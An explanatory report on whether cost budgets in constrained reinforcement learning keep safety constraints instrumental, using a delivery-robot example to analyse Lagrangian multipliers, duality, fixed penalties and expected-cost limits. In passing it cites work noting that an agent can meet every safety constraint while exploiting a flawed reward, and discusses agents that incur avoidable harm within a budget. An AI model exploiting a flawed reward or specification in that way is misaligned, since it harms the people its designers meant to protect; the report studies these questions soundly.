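# Do cost budgets in constrained reinforcement learning keep safety constraints instrumental?

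## What is a cost budget, and what would it mean for a safety constraint to stay instrumental?

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an AI system to do a task as well as it can while keeping some measure of harm under a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and learns by trial and error to get more of it. The constrained version adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe or unwanted events, and a budget, which caps the agent's average cost. Researchers have applied the method to simulated robots and, more recently, to language models.

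Designers intend the budget as a side condition that rules out some behaviour but gives the agent no reason to reduce cost further once it meets the limit. An agent could depart from this intention by using up the budget whether or not that helps with the task, or by continuing to reduce cost for its own sake after meeting the limit.

### A delivery robot with a budget

Take a robot that carries parcels around a building and sometimes bumps into things. Every delivered parcel brings a reward of 1 and every bump a cost of 1. The robot's policy, π, is the rule that turns sensor readings into movements; in practice it is usually a neural network. Let J_R(π) stand for the total reward the policy earns in a shift, averaged over many shifts, and J_C(π) for the total cost, averaged the same way. The designer chooses a budget d, say 25 bumps a shift, and poses the problem:

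maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A problem of this form is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety constraint and lists this cap on expected cumulative cost among the most popular. Some of the others are stricter. One, for example, requires cost to stay under the limit in every episode with probability one. The cap on expected cost limits only the average. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example with a budget of d = 25. A policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10, so it is well within the budget even though one episode in ten reaches four times that budget.

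Research benchmarks use cost signals similar to the robot's bumps. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated control tasks, assigns a cost for colliding with obstacles, exceeding a speed limit, touching the ground with a restricted limb or leaving the permitted region. The best-known version for language models is Safe RLHF, a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the reward comes from a model trained on people's judgements of helpfulness, the cost comes from a second model trained on judgements of harmfulness, and training caps the expected cost.

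In the CMDP, cost determines only whether a policy is admissible and is not part of the objective. Among policies within the budget, one that delivers 40 parcels with 3 bumps ranks equal to one that delivers 40 with 24, and one that delivers 41 with 25 ranks above both.

Lagrangian methods, a standard way of enforcing the budget, train the policy on reward minus λ times cost, where the weight λ is called the multiplier. Training raises λ while measured cost exceeds the budget d and lowers it while cost is under d.

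### Why set a limit instead of a price?

The obvious alternative to a cost budget is a fixed penalty. The designer decides that a bump is worth, say, minus two parcels, then trains the robot on the combined score. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this mixes the task specification with the safety specification, when the two should be separate. A designer usually knows what level of safety is acceptable but cannot work out before training which penalty will produce it. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything.

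The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks by the same authors, makes the point more plainly with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. Under a constraint, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

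Ray and colleagues also conjectured that a separate safety specification would carry over better between tasks. When a robot switches from assembling one product to another, the old reward is of little use, but the cost for striking a human still applies.

Their remaining argument, the most relevant to side conditions, is that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, where the requirement is satisfied and reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. The threshold d corresponds to that point. If they are right, an agent that ignores cost below d misses no useful gain in safety.

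How often they are right depends on what the cost counts. Saturation is plausible for speed, since a robot that already moves slowly enough to stop in time gains little from slowing further. But the cost function already reflects that saturation. In *CRAX*, driving under the speed limit incurs no cost, and the budget limits how often the robot may speed. The argument is weaker for collisions, because breaking a twenty-fourth vase does as much damage as breaking a twenty-sixth. Ray and colleagues used d = 25 in all their constrained experiments, on both sparse and crowded layouts, so 25 is unlikely to mark the saturation point in each. Their scoring rule also conflicts with the idea of saturation. Between two agents that both comply and earn the same return, they prefer the one with the lower average cost over training, reasoning that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk.

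British safety regulation works on a different principle. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from the Health and Safety Executive, an employer must reduce a risk further unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. The rule does not require zero risk, but the duty ends only when the next reduction would take too great a sacrifice for its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major accident hazards, applies the rule even to residual risks that are not unduly high, and adds periodic review. A robot under this rule would take a detour around a vase that sacrifices no reward as readily after three bumps as after thirty, whereas the CMDP gives it no reason to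 do so while it is within budget. Whether a side condition is desirable therefore depends on the harm, and the saturation argument does not settle the question for countable damage.

Ray and colleagues also report an objection from critics, who argue that people can get the cost function wrong as easily as the reward function. If a robot's cost counts bumps into furniture but not bumps into people, a policy well inside its budget can still hurt someone. On this view, constraints only move the alignment problem, the problem of making an agent behave as its users intend, from one function to another. Ray and colleagues reply that techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. Safe RLHF learns its cost function this way.

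The reply shows that constraints are compatible with learning from people, but not that the learned cost is correct. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the same complaint seven years later, that satisfying a cost condition does not prove that the specification expressed every relevant harm. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can also satisfy all its safety constraints while exploiting a flawed reward. The critics are right about all this, but their objection concerns what the cost measures, which is a separate question from how an agent treats a limit on a well-specified cost.

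### Two senses of "instrumental"

Something is instrumental if it matters only for the sake of something else, and terminal if an agent pursues it for its own sake. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a blogger who wants subscribers, for whom writing an insightful post is an instrumental goal.

A cost budget can be instrumental in two senses. For the designer, it is instrumental because it serves the aim of avoiding harm; the designer doesn't care about the number 25 itself. For the agent, the constraint stays instrumental if the policy gives cost no more weight than compliance requires. A budget can serve the designer's aim without staying instrumental for the agent, and vice versa. A robot that parks in a corner all day avoids harm, as the designer wanted, but gives cost far more weight than compliance requires. A robot that averages exactly 25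 bumps because each one speeds up a delivery treats the budget purely as a limit, but serves the designer badly if the designer set d too high. This report's question is about the agent, so the second sense is the relevant one.

That sense is slightly loose, because a side condition is not really a means to anything the agent pursues. Moral philosophy has a more precise version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick held that rights are side constraints on conduct. On this view, a person's reason for not committing murder is not that this helps to minimise murders. If it were, that person ought to kill one innocent to stop somebody else from killing three, which Nozick denies.

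Anthropic makes the same distinction in the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. It lists a few hard constraints, such as never giving serious help to people who seek weapons capable of mass casualties, and says these work as "boundaries or filters" on Claude's actions. They forbid Claude to assist a bioweapons attack but do not direct it to prevent such attacks wherever it can. Yet Anthropic also wants Claude to place "terminal value" on broad safety, which includes not undermining legitimate human oversight, so that this behaviour does not depend on Claude accepting the arguments for it. A developer can want one safety requirement to stay a boundary and another to become a goal, so terminal weight on safety is not always a fault, even though it departs from what a budget specifies.

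Unlike both of these, a budget permits some of what it restricts. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) separates "budget" tasks, which allow a certain amount of cost, from "binary" tasks, which allow none. Agents that comply can differ in how much cost they incur only if the budget is positive. When d is zero, they all incur zero cost, so we can't infer from their cost records why they stay within the limit.

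### Three dispositions and what each predicts

Here, a disposition is a stable pattern in a policy's choices, with no assumption about inner motives. An agent that treats the cost limit d as a side condition chooses by reward alone among the policies that meet it. An agent that treats the limit as an allowance to use up raises its cost to d whether or not doing so increases reward. An agent that minimises cost as an end in itself gives up reward to push cost below d.

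Suppose the delivery robot has two routes. Through the corridor it delivers 30 parcels a shift with no bumps, and through the workshop it delivers 50 parcels with 40 bumps. With d = 25, a side-condition robot takes the workshop on five shifts in eight, averaging 42.5 parcels and 25 bumps a shift. An allowance-spending robot that also delivers as many parcels as its allowance permits has the same averages. A cost-minimising robot always takes the corridor.

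If the budget rises to 60, the side-condition robot takes the workshop route every time and stops at 40 bumps, since further bumps deliver no parcels. The allowance-spender adds 20 more bumps to use up the budget, while the cost-minimiser stays in the corridor.

If the budget returns to 25 and someone clears a second aisle through the workshop, as fast as the first but with only 20 bumps, the side-condition robot can deliver 50 parcels every shift. Its cost may settle anywhere from 20 to 25, because occasionally using the old aisle doesn't reduce deliveries and nothing in the problem favours a lower cost within the budget. The allowance-spender's cost will stay at 25. The cost-minimiser would use the new aisle every time if the corridor were closed.

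In the last case, the parcels run out at noon and the robot is left waiting among fragile stock. Any bump in the afternoon is gratuitous cost, because it falls within the budget but earns no reward. The table lists the general predictions. In it, a budget is binding if the best policy uses all of it, and slack if some is left over.

| Change | Limit as side condition | Spending the allowance | Minimising cost as an end |
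|---|---|---|---|
| The budget rises | Cost rises only as far as it buys reward | Cost rises to the new limit | Cost stays where it was |
| Cost can fall for free | If the budget is slack, no preference; if binding, takes the cut and uses the room to earn more reward | Total cost stays at the limit | Takes the cut, and total cost falls |
| Cost buys nothing | Cost is incidental and bears no relation to d | Cost climbs to the limit | Cost falls as low as it can go |

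A cost of exactly 25 under a budget of 25 is weak evidence that an agent tries to use up its budget for its own sake, because an agent that treats the budget as a side condition also reaches 25 when the budget is binding. Cutting cost without losing reward is weak evidence of the opposite tendency, since an agent that is indifferent to cost within the budget might do the same. Cost that earns no reward is stronger evidence of deliberate spending if it rises and falls with the budget d, because a clumsy robot would bump into things about as often under a budget of 60 as under one of 25. The clearest sign of cost-minimising is an agent that gives up parcels to avoid bumps while it has budget to spare.

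### Where the limit resides

The limit described so far is part of the stated problem, where it is a side condition by definition. Whether it remains one during training and in the trained policy is a separate question.

In a Lagrangian method, the limit is part of the training procedure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, writes the objective as J_R − λ[J_C − d], which training maximises over policies and minimises over λ. When the bracket is multiplied out, the budget d contributes a term λd that is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which way the policy changes at a given λ. Only the rule that updates λ uses d. The policy itself learns from reward minus λ times cost, so at a given λ every bump carries the same penalty whether the average is 5 or 50.

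The trained policy is a third place where the limit can appear, but it need not. In the basic formulation that Wachi and colleagues give, a policy maps the current state to probabilities over actions. Unless the state includes the budget, the policy receives no information about how much of it remains. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* therefore adds the remaining budget and the time left in the episode to the state in budget tasks. The constrained decision transformer, a neural network that generates actions from a target reward and a target cost, takes the limit as an input and subtracts each cost from it as the episode proceeds. Even then, the policy may not follow the limit closely. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that some pretrained policies of this type overshot the target cost and others stayed excessively far below it.

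Engineers can also enforce the limit outside the policy at runtime. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a layer that tracks the remaining budget, turns it into a threshold for each step, and replaces any proposed action whose cost would exceed that threshold. The policy itself may then have any of the three dispositions.

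These differences affect how to run the tests in the table. If a policy receives d as an input, the experimenter can change the budget without retraining, and the response is evidence about the policy. If the policy never receives d, changing d after training has no effect, so the experimenter has to train again under the new budget and compare the two results. Any difference between them is primarily evidence about the training procedure.

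## Does the best policy under a budget spend all of it?

The best policy spends the whole budget whenever the limit lowers the reward it can achieve, and may leave some unspent otherwise. The problem states the limit as a side condition, but that alone does not determine which case applies. A small example shows both cases.

Suppose the delivery robot makes one trip per episode and can choose between two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, and the slow route earns 6 at no cost. The budget is d = 1. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected reward is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 4p, so the budget caps p at one quarter. At that cap, the expected reward is 7 and the expected cost is 1, which is the whole budget.

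### How the multiplier enters the optimum

The Lagrangian puts reward and budget into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For any fixed λ, the largest value of L over all policies is at least the best reward available within the budget. This is because a policy within the budget has J_C − d at or below zero, which makes the second term of L zero or positive. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on the best reward, and the optimal multiplier, λ*, gives the lowest bound.

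In the example, L is 6 + λ + 4p(1 − λ). For λ below 1, the maximum is at p = 1, which gives a ceiling of 10 − 3λ. For λ above 1, the maximum is at p = 0, which gives a ceiling of 6 + λ. The two lines cross at λ* = 1, where the ceiling is 7, the same as what the best policy earns.

In many optimisation problems, the lowest ceiling is higher than the best achievable value. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the two are equal in constrained reinforcement learning if rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly under the budget. The second requirement is Slater's condition, which the slow route satisfies here. The proof assumes that any policy can be chosen. There may be a gap when policies are limited to those a neural network can represent, but a sufficiently flexible network makes it as small as one likes.

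Complementary slackness now follows. A best policy π* has the score J_R(π*) + λ*(d − J_C(π*)). This score cannot exceed the ceiling, which equals J_R(π*), so λ*(d − J_C(π*)) cannot be positive. Neither factor is negative, so the product is zero, which means that λ* = 0 or the policy uses exactly the full budget. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) cites the rule as a consequence of Slater's condition. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) uses it in the other direction, as one of several conditions that together guarantee that a policy is optimal.

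If the budget rises to 5, the robot always takes the fast route. It earns 10, spends 4 and leaves 1 unused, and λ* falls to 0. With a budget of exactly 4, the robot still always takes the fast route but uses the whole budget, and any λ between 0 and 1 gives the same lowest ceiling. So a policy can spend its whole budget even when a larger budget would not increase its reward.

### What one more unit of budget buys

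The multiplier λ* also measures how much reward one more unit of budget would add. If the budget rises from 1 to 2, the robot can take the fast route on half its trips and earn 8, a gain of 1, which is the value of λ*. Economists call this a shadow price, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) interprets the multiplier in constrained reinforcement learning the same way. *CLAUSE* (2025), which describes a question-answering system with budgets on interaction steps and text tokens, states as a proposition that, under standard regularity conditions, λ* is the derivative of the best achievable reward with respect to the budget. In that system, the multiplier on tokens measures how much accuracy one more token would add.

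In the route example, the best achievable reward is 6 + d for a budget d up to 4, and 10 for any larger budget. Paternain and colleagues show that the best achievable reward is always a concave function of the budget, so each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. They take the best policies for two budgets and show that, for any weighting, some third policy has the weighted average of their rewards and of their costs. The same weighted average of the two budgets therefore allows at least that much reward.

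The same mixing argument shows that an optimal policy leaves budget unspent only if it already earns as much as any policy could without the limit. Suppose a policy has budget to spare but earns less than that. Mixing in a little of the best unconstrained policy would raise its reward while keeping its cost under d, so the original policy was not optimal. In general, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a zero multiplier means only that a small relaxation of the budget has no first-order benefit. Under a cap on expected cost, concavity extends this to relaxations of any size.

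### Cost that buys nothing

A third route might also earn 10 but have a cost of 4.8, perhaps because it runs past a shelf that the robot tends to clip. Under a budget of 5, always taking this route is within the limit and earns as much as always taking the fast one, so the two policies tie, as does any mixture of them. The extra 0.8 is gratuitous cost, which the CMDP does not penalize.

A budget of 1 gives a different result. If the robot mixed the third route with the slow one, it could take the third route on only about 21 per cent of trips and would earn 6.83, compared with 7 with the fast route. Wasted cost now uses up budget that could have earned reward elsewhere. In general, no optimal policy wastes cost when λ* is above zero. Every optimal policy then spends exactly d, but removing wasted cost without losing reward would produce an optimal policy that spends less than d, which is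 a contradiction.

The formulation therefore permits unnecessary cost only where extra budget would not increase reward. When the budget is tight, maximising reward rules out unnecessary cost as a by-product, but when the budget is generous, the agent is indifferent to it. An agent can use its whole budget in either case, so full spending doesn't show which case applies. For example, with a budget of 4.8, a robot that always takes the third route uses the whole budget and earns the maximum reward, but incurs 0.8 more cost per trip than it needs to.

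The CMDP doesn't determine whether an agent will incur this cost. The designer could break ties in favour of lower cost, or lower the budget to 4. With a budget of 4, always taking the fast route is the only optimal policy, and no reward is lost. But choosing that budget requires knowing the lowest cost at which the maximum reward is achievable, which a designer rarely knows before training.

### Why the best policy may act at random

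With a budget of 1, the robot takes the fast route on a random quarter of its trips. It has to randomise because always taking the slow route costs 0 and always taking the fast route costs 4. A deterministic robot would have to take the slow route every time, for a reward of 6. The multiplier doesn't remove the need to randomise. At λ = 1, both routes have a shaped reward of 6, so a fixed penalty of that size would not favour the one-in-four mixture over any other.

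An optimal policy can need little randomness. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the optimal policy of a CMDP randomises in at most as many states as there are constraints. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a related result for one class of problems, in which the agent randomises once at the start and then follows a deterministic policy. With one budget, the agent chooses between two deterministic policies that differ in a single state.

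The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that requiring a deterministic policy can reduce reward by as much as the difference between the best and worst policies. But its author concedes that it is hard to get people to accept randomisation in applications such as autonomous driving. Engineers can make random choices reproducible by controlling the random number generator, but they still have to explain why the vehicle took the riskier option on a given occasion. Excluding randomness also makes the problem harder to solve, because even checking whether a deterministic policy can satisfy the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

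A deterministic robot with a budget of 1 takes the slow route every time and spends none of its budget. Its cost record looks like that of an agent that minimises cost as an end in itself, but the robot chose by reward alone among the deterministic policies that comply with the budget.

### What a limit on the average allows

The optimal robot incurs four times its budget on one trip in four, which is as often as a budget on expected cost can allow. By Markov's inequality, if costs are never negative and average at most d, no more than one trip in k can cost k times d or more. The budget still permits a cost of a hundred times d on one trip in a hundred.

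For small budgets this gives some protection. Wachi and colleagues include a similar inequality for unsafe states, in which the probability of ever entering one is at most the expected number of steps spent in them. A budget of 0.05 such steps therefore keeps the chance of any visit to 5 per cent or less. A budget of 25 gives no such guarantee, because a probability can't exceed one.

The multiplier λ does nothing about a bad tail as long as the mean cost is within budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* points out that the rule for updating λ uses only the difference between mean cost and budget, so two policies with the same mean have the same effect on λ even if one spreads its cost evenly and the other concentrates it in a few disastrous episodes. The paper proposes judging policies by the average cost of their worst 10 per cent of episodes. If the robot had to keep that average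 at or below 1, it could take the fast route at most once in forty trips, because a quarter of the worst tenth would then cost 4 each and the rest nothing.

| What must stay at or below 1 | Share of trips on the fast route | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of all trips | 1 in 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of trips | 1 in 40 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Cost of every trip | None | 6 | 0 |

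Averaging also lets an agent concentrate harm in situations that rarely arise. Chong and colleagues give the example of a person who may win the lottery and must keep the expected share of time spent broke to 0.3 or less. Without a win, buying a yacht would raise that share to 0.4, so the person doesn't buy one. If the odds of winning were below one in eleven, the optimal policy after a win is to squander the prize, because going broke in such an unlikely case barely raises the average.

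An optimal agent can also look too cautious. In a problem by the operations researcher Moshe Haviv, which Chong and colleagues analyse, an agent must keep its expected share of time in bad states to at most 0.125. Half the time, chance sends it to a situation where that share is 0.2 whatever it does. Otherwise it chooses between an option that pays $10 a step and one that pays $20 a step with a share of 0.1. The $20 option would meet the limit on its own, but averaging it with the 0.2 from the other half gives 0.15, so the best policy takes the $10 option. An observer who saw only this choice might conclude that the agent gives up reward to avoid cost for its own sake, when it is actually compensating for cost in a branch it did not enter. To judge whether an agent overspends or underspends, an observer must therefore average over all the situations the budget covers.

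### Limits that hold in every episode

A stricter limit avoids some of these problems. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study constraints under which accumulated cost must stay within the budget at every moment, with probability one. Their example is a car's fuel tank, since a car cannot use more fuel than it has, even if its expected use is within the limit. They show that the optimal policy under an expected-cost budget can violate such a constraint by an arbitrarily large amount. Tightening the expected budget until the policy complies is not a general solution, because the loss of reward can also be arbitrarily large.

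Under a limit of this type, the best policy commonly leaves some budget unspent. Suppose the robot makes three trips in a shift and its total cost may never exceed 10. It can take the fast route twice and the slow route once, which earns 26 at a cost of 8. It can't use the remaining 2 units because another fast trip would need 4. If the limit of 10 applied only to the average cost per shift, the robot could average two and a half fast trips per shift, earn 28 and use the whole budget. McMahan and Zhu compare their problem to packing a knapsack, where the best selection of items may leave some space unfilled because no other item fits.

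Interpreting λ* as a price also fails here. When the limit applies to every trip, the robot earns 6 if the limit is below 4 and 10 if it is 4 or more. The reward therefore stays the same as the limit rises from 1 to 3, then jumps by 4 when the limit reaches 4. McMahan and Zhu prove that such jumps can occur whenever a budget applies at every moment. They also prove that randomising does not help, because for every random policy, some deterministic policy earns at least as much and never accumulates more cost.

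The agent needs to know how much of the budget it has spent. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, using the example of a robot that must plan around its remaining energy. In their formulation, the episode ends once cost exceeds the budget. McMahan and Zhu object that the agent keeps the reward it has already collected, which gives it an incentive to take unsafe actions. Near the end of a shift, for instance, the robot has little future reward to lose by exceeding the budget.

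Some problems have no policy that satisfies a strict limit. If Haviv's agent had to stay at or below 0.125 with probability one, no choice would satisfy the limit, because chance takes the agent to 0.2 half the time regardless of what it chooses. Chong and colleagues suggest applying constraints only to consequences that the agent's decisions control. In a crowded building, some bumps happen whatever a robot does, so its designers would have to decide which bumps to count before setting how many to allow.

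### Does full spending mean the constraint has failed?

An agent that uses every bump it is allowed may go against the purpose of the limit, depending on how the designer chose d.

Suppose the cost in the route example measures noise, and the people in the building notice nothing as long as it averages 1 unit a trip or less. A robot that kept to the slow route would then give up a unit of reward per trip without benefiting anyone, so it is correct to spend the budget. The same is true of budgets on tokens or fuel, where the designer has set the resource aside for the task.

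Suppose instead that each unit of cost is a broken vase, and that the designer chose a budget of 1 because it was a round number. The slow route breaks no vases, so every vase the robot breaks is avoidable. The robot has followed its instructions exactly, but the budget permits the damage. With a multiplier of λ* = 1, saving one more vase would reduce reward by one unit, so if a vase is worth more than that, the budget is too loose. The designer doesn't need this comparison to reject the third route, because switching from it to the fast route avoids 0.8 units of cost without losing any reward.

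Benchmark budgets look more like round numbers. Ray and colleagues used a limit of 25 on every layout, and *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* uses the same limit for both navigation tasks, where the cost counts several kinds of safety violation, and locomotion tasks, where it counts steps above a speed threshold. An agent that uses all 25 on such a task may still be treating the limit as a side condition.

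## Can a fixed price on cost replace the limit?

Lagrangian training adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes. Fixing λ at its ideal value, λ*, from the start and dropping the limit doesn't work in general, though it would be simpler. An agent that maximises reward minus λ* times cost may meet the budget only by luck, and in some problems another option scores higher than the best compliant one whatever the value of λ.

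### Prices in the two-route example

The fast route earns 10 at a cost of 4, and the slow route earns 6 at no cost. Under a budget of 1, the best policy takes the fast route on one trip in four. The table shows what happens if the designer replaces that budget with a price near λ* = 1.

| Price λ | Fast route's score | Slow route's score | Best choice | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.4 | 6 | Always fast | 4 |
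| 1 | 6 | 6 | Any mixture | Anything from 0 to 4 |
| 1.1 | 5.6 | 6 | Always slow | 0 |

No price makes the robot stop at a cost of 1, because the average cost jumps from 4 to 0 as the price passes 1.

The price also doesn't depend on the exact budget, since λ* is 1 for every budget between 0 and 4. A designer who wants an average cost of 1 and another who wants an average of 3 would therefore train their robots on the same reward.

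Fixing the price at λ* can also fail when the budget is slack. With a budget of 5, λ* is 0, so the robot trains on reward alone. If the building had another route that earned 10 at a cost of 9, it would tie with the fast route on reward, and the robot might always take it and exceed the budget. A small positive price would fix this case, but the designer would no longer be using λ*.

### Why the ideal price leaves a tie

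In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári calls the belief that the right multiplier is enough "the scalarization fallacy". His argument covers any problem with finitely many states and actions. Once the multiplier is fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single reward, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. In the constrained problem, however, every deterministic policy may be suboptimal. When that happens, some policy that is optimal for the combined reward is not optimal under the constraint. The policy the designer wants gets the top score at λ*, but so do infinitely many others.

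He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does, so always playing rock is as good as any other strategy. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win every round. The only way she can keep Bob from exploiting her strategy is to play each move a third of the time too.

In the constrained problem, the agent is in Alice's position and the multiplier λ is in Bob's. With the budget term λd included, the robot's one-in-four mixture scores 7 at every λ. Always taking the fast route also scores 7 at λ = 1, but only 4 at λ = 2. A multiplier that rises when the agent exceeds the budget can therefore make always taking the fast route score worse than the mixture, whereas a fixed price stays the same however far the agent exceeds the budget.

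Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two requirements. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible of the rest at a base, where it can never stay for two steps running. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the problem. If the designer instead pays 1 for each step at the base and a fixed amount for each step in a region, three things can happen:

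- If both regions pay less than 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions.
- If one region pays more than 1 and more than the other, the agent stays there permanently.
- If both pay exactly 1, every policy earns the same.

The ideal prices are those in the last case, where the agent has no basis for choosing between the tied options. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common, because constrained problems often require randomisation, which maximising a fixed reward never does.

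### When the right answer loses at every price

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper against fixed penalties in deep learning, describes a different failure. In its example, the task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. Here sin x is the cost, and a lower cos x means better performance. As x increases, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the answer is the largest x the limit allows. With ε = 0.6, this gives sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8. The multiplier is then λ* = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, the rate at which cos x would fall as the limit is loosened.

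Replacing the limit with a fixed price c means minimising cos x + c sin x. The graph of this sum is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end of the interval. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1, the same result as with no limit. For any c above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is as low as possible and cos x is as high as possible. Setting c to 0.75 does not help, because the right answer then scores 1.25, the worst value on the interval.

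In the two-route example, the right policy ties with the wrong ones at the ideal price, but in the cosine example the right answer never ties for best. The same happens when a robot must choose one route and keep to it, if a middle route earns 7 at a cost of 2. Under a budget of 2, the middle route is the best choice. But it beats the slow route only if λ is below 0.5, and the fast route only if λ is above 1.5, so no price makes it the best choice.

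Ramirez and colleagues explain that, in general, a fixed price can reach only the points on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve between performance and cost. On a plot of reward against cost for the robot's routes, the envelope runs straight from the slow route to the fast one and passes above the middle route, so no fixed price can reach the middle route.

### What zero duality gap does and does not rescue

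Randomising removes this second kind of failure. A robot that can mix its routes doesn't need the middle one, because taking the fast and slow routes equally often earns 8 on average at the same cost of 2. Likewise, choosing x = 0 with probability 0.4 and x = π/2 with probability 0.6 gives an average sin x of 0.6 and an average cos x of 0.4. This average cos x is half the best value any single x achieves within the limit.

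The zero-duality-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues relies on this. In the cosine problem with a single x, the best bound any price gives is 0.4 and the best achievable value is 0.8, a gap of 0.4. Mixing lowers the achievable value to 0.4 and closes the gap. So under a limit on expected cost, the cosine failure cannot occur if the agent may choose any randomised policy, but it can if the designer allows only deterministic ones.

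The theorem guarantees that every optimal compliant policy reaches the best score at λ*, but policies that exceed the limit can tie with them. Paternain and colleagues observed that varying the price traces the same Pareto front as varying the limit, where the front is the set of policies whose reward cannot rise without more cost. For the two-route robot, that front is a straight line from the slow route to the fast one. At a price of 1, every point on that line scores equally well, whereas a limit selects a single point.

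The 2019 paper called the constrained problem and its multiplier version equivalent. Two years later, the same four researchers wrote in the monitoring paper that this equivalence applies to the optimal value, and that recovering an optimal policy from λ* can be as hard as solving the original problem. Researchers still cite the theorem to justify Lagrangian training. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites it for teams of agents, each of which adjusts its own multiplier after every episode. The theorem would not justify fixing those multipliers in advance.

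### Could a different reward express the limit?

Replacing "task reward minus a multiple of cost" with a different reward does not always help. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies a broad class of goals that depend on how often an agent takes each action in each state, including constrained problems. It proves that some of these goals match no stationary reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current state and action and never changes. The proof uses the same fact as Szepesvári's, that any stationary reward has a deterministic optimal policy. With two routes, whatever rewards the designer assigns, either one route is better or they tie, so no choice of rewards makes taking the fast route on one trip in four the only optimal policy.

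The paper's title refers to its remedy, a reward that changes over time. One algorithm, the "cost player", keeps revising the reward while a second finds a good policy for each revision. The average of those policies converges to a solution, even if none of them solves the problem alone. The two-route robot would take the fast route in about a quarter of the rounds and the slow route in the rest.

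How much this matters depends on what it means for a reward to express a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some reward. A designer who wants the robot to take the middle route can give that route a reward of 1 and the others 0, but only if the designer knows before training that the middle route is the right one.

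Skalse and Abate therefore use a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies in the right order. Training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters. They prove that only a weighted sum of the separate rewards can pass this test. The goal of maximising one quantity once another has reached a threshold fails it, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy reaches the threshold. At λ = 1, for example, the robot scores 6 whether it uses the one-in-four mixture, always takes the slow route or always takes the fast one. Under the budget, the mixture is best, always taking the slow route is acceptable and always taking the fast route is inadmissible.

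The dispute also bears on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies the preferences for which this holds and shows that a constrained objective can violate two of the required axioms. The delivery robot's objective, with its budget of 1, violates both.

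The independence axiom requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option. Always taking the slow route is better than always taking the fast one, which breaks the budget. Now suppose the robot follows one of these policies on a fifth of trips and takes the slow route on the rest. The preference reverses, because taking the fast route on a fifth of trips stays within the budget and raises the average reward to 6.8.

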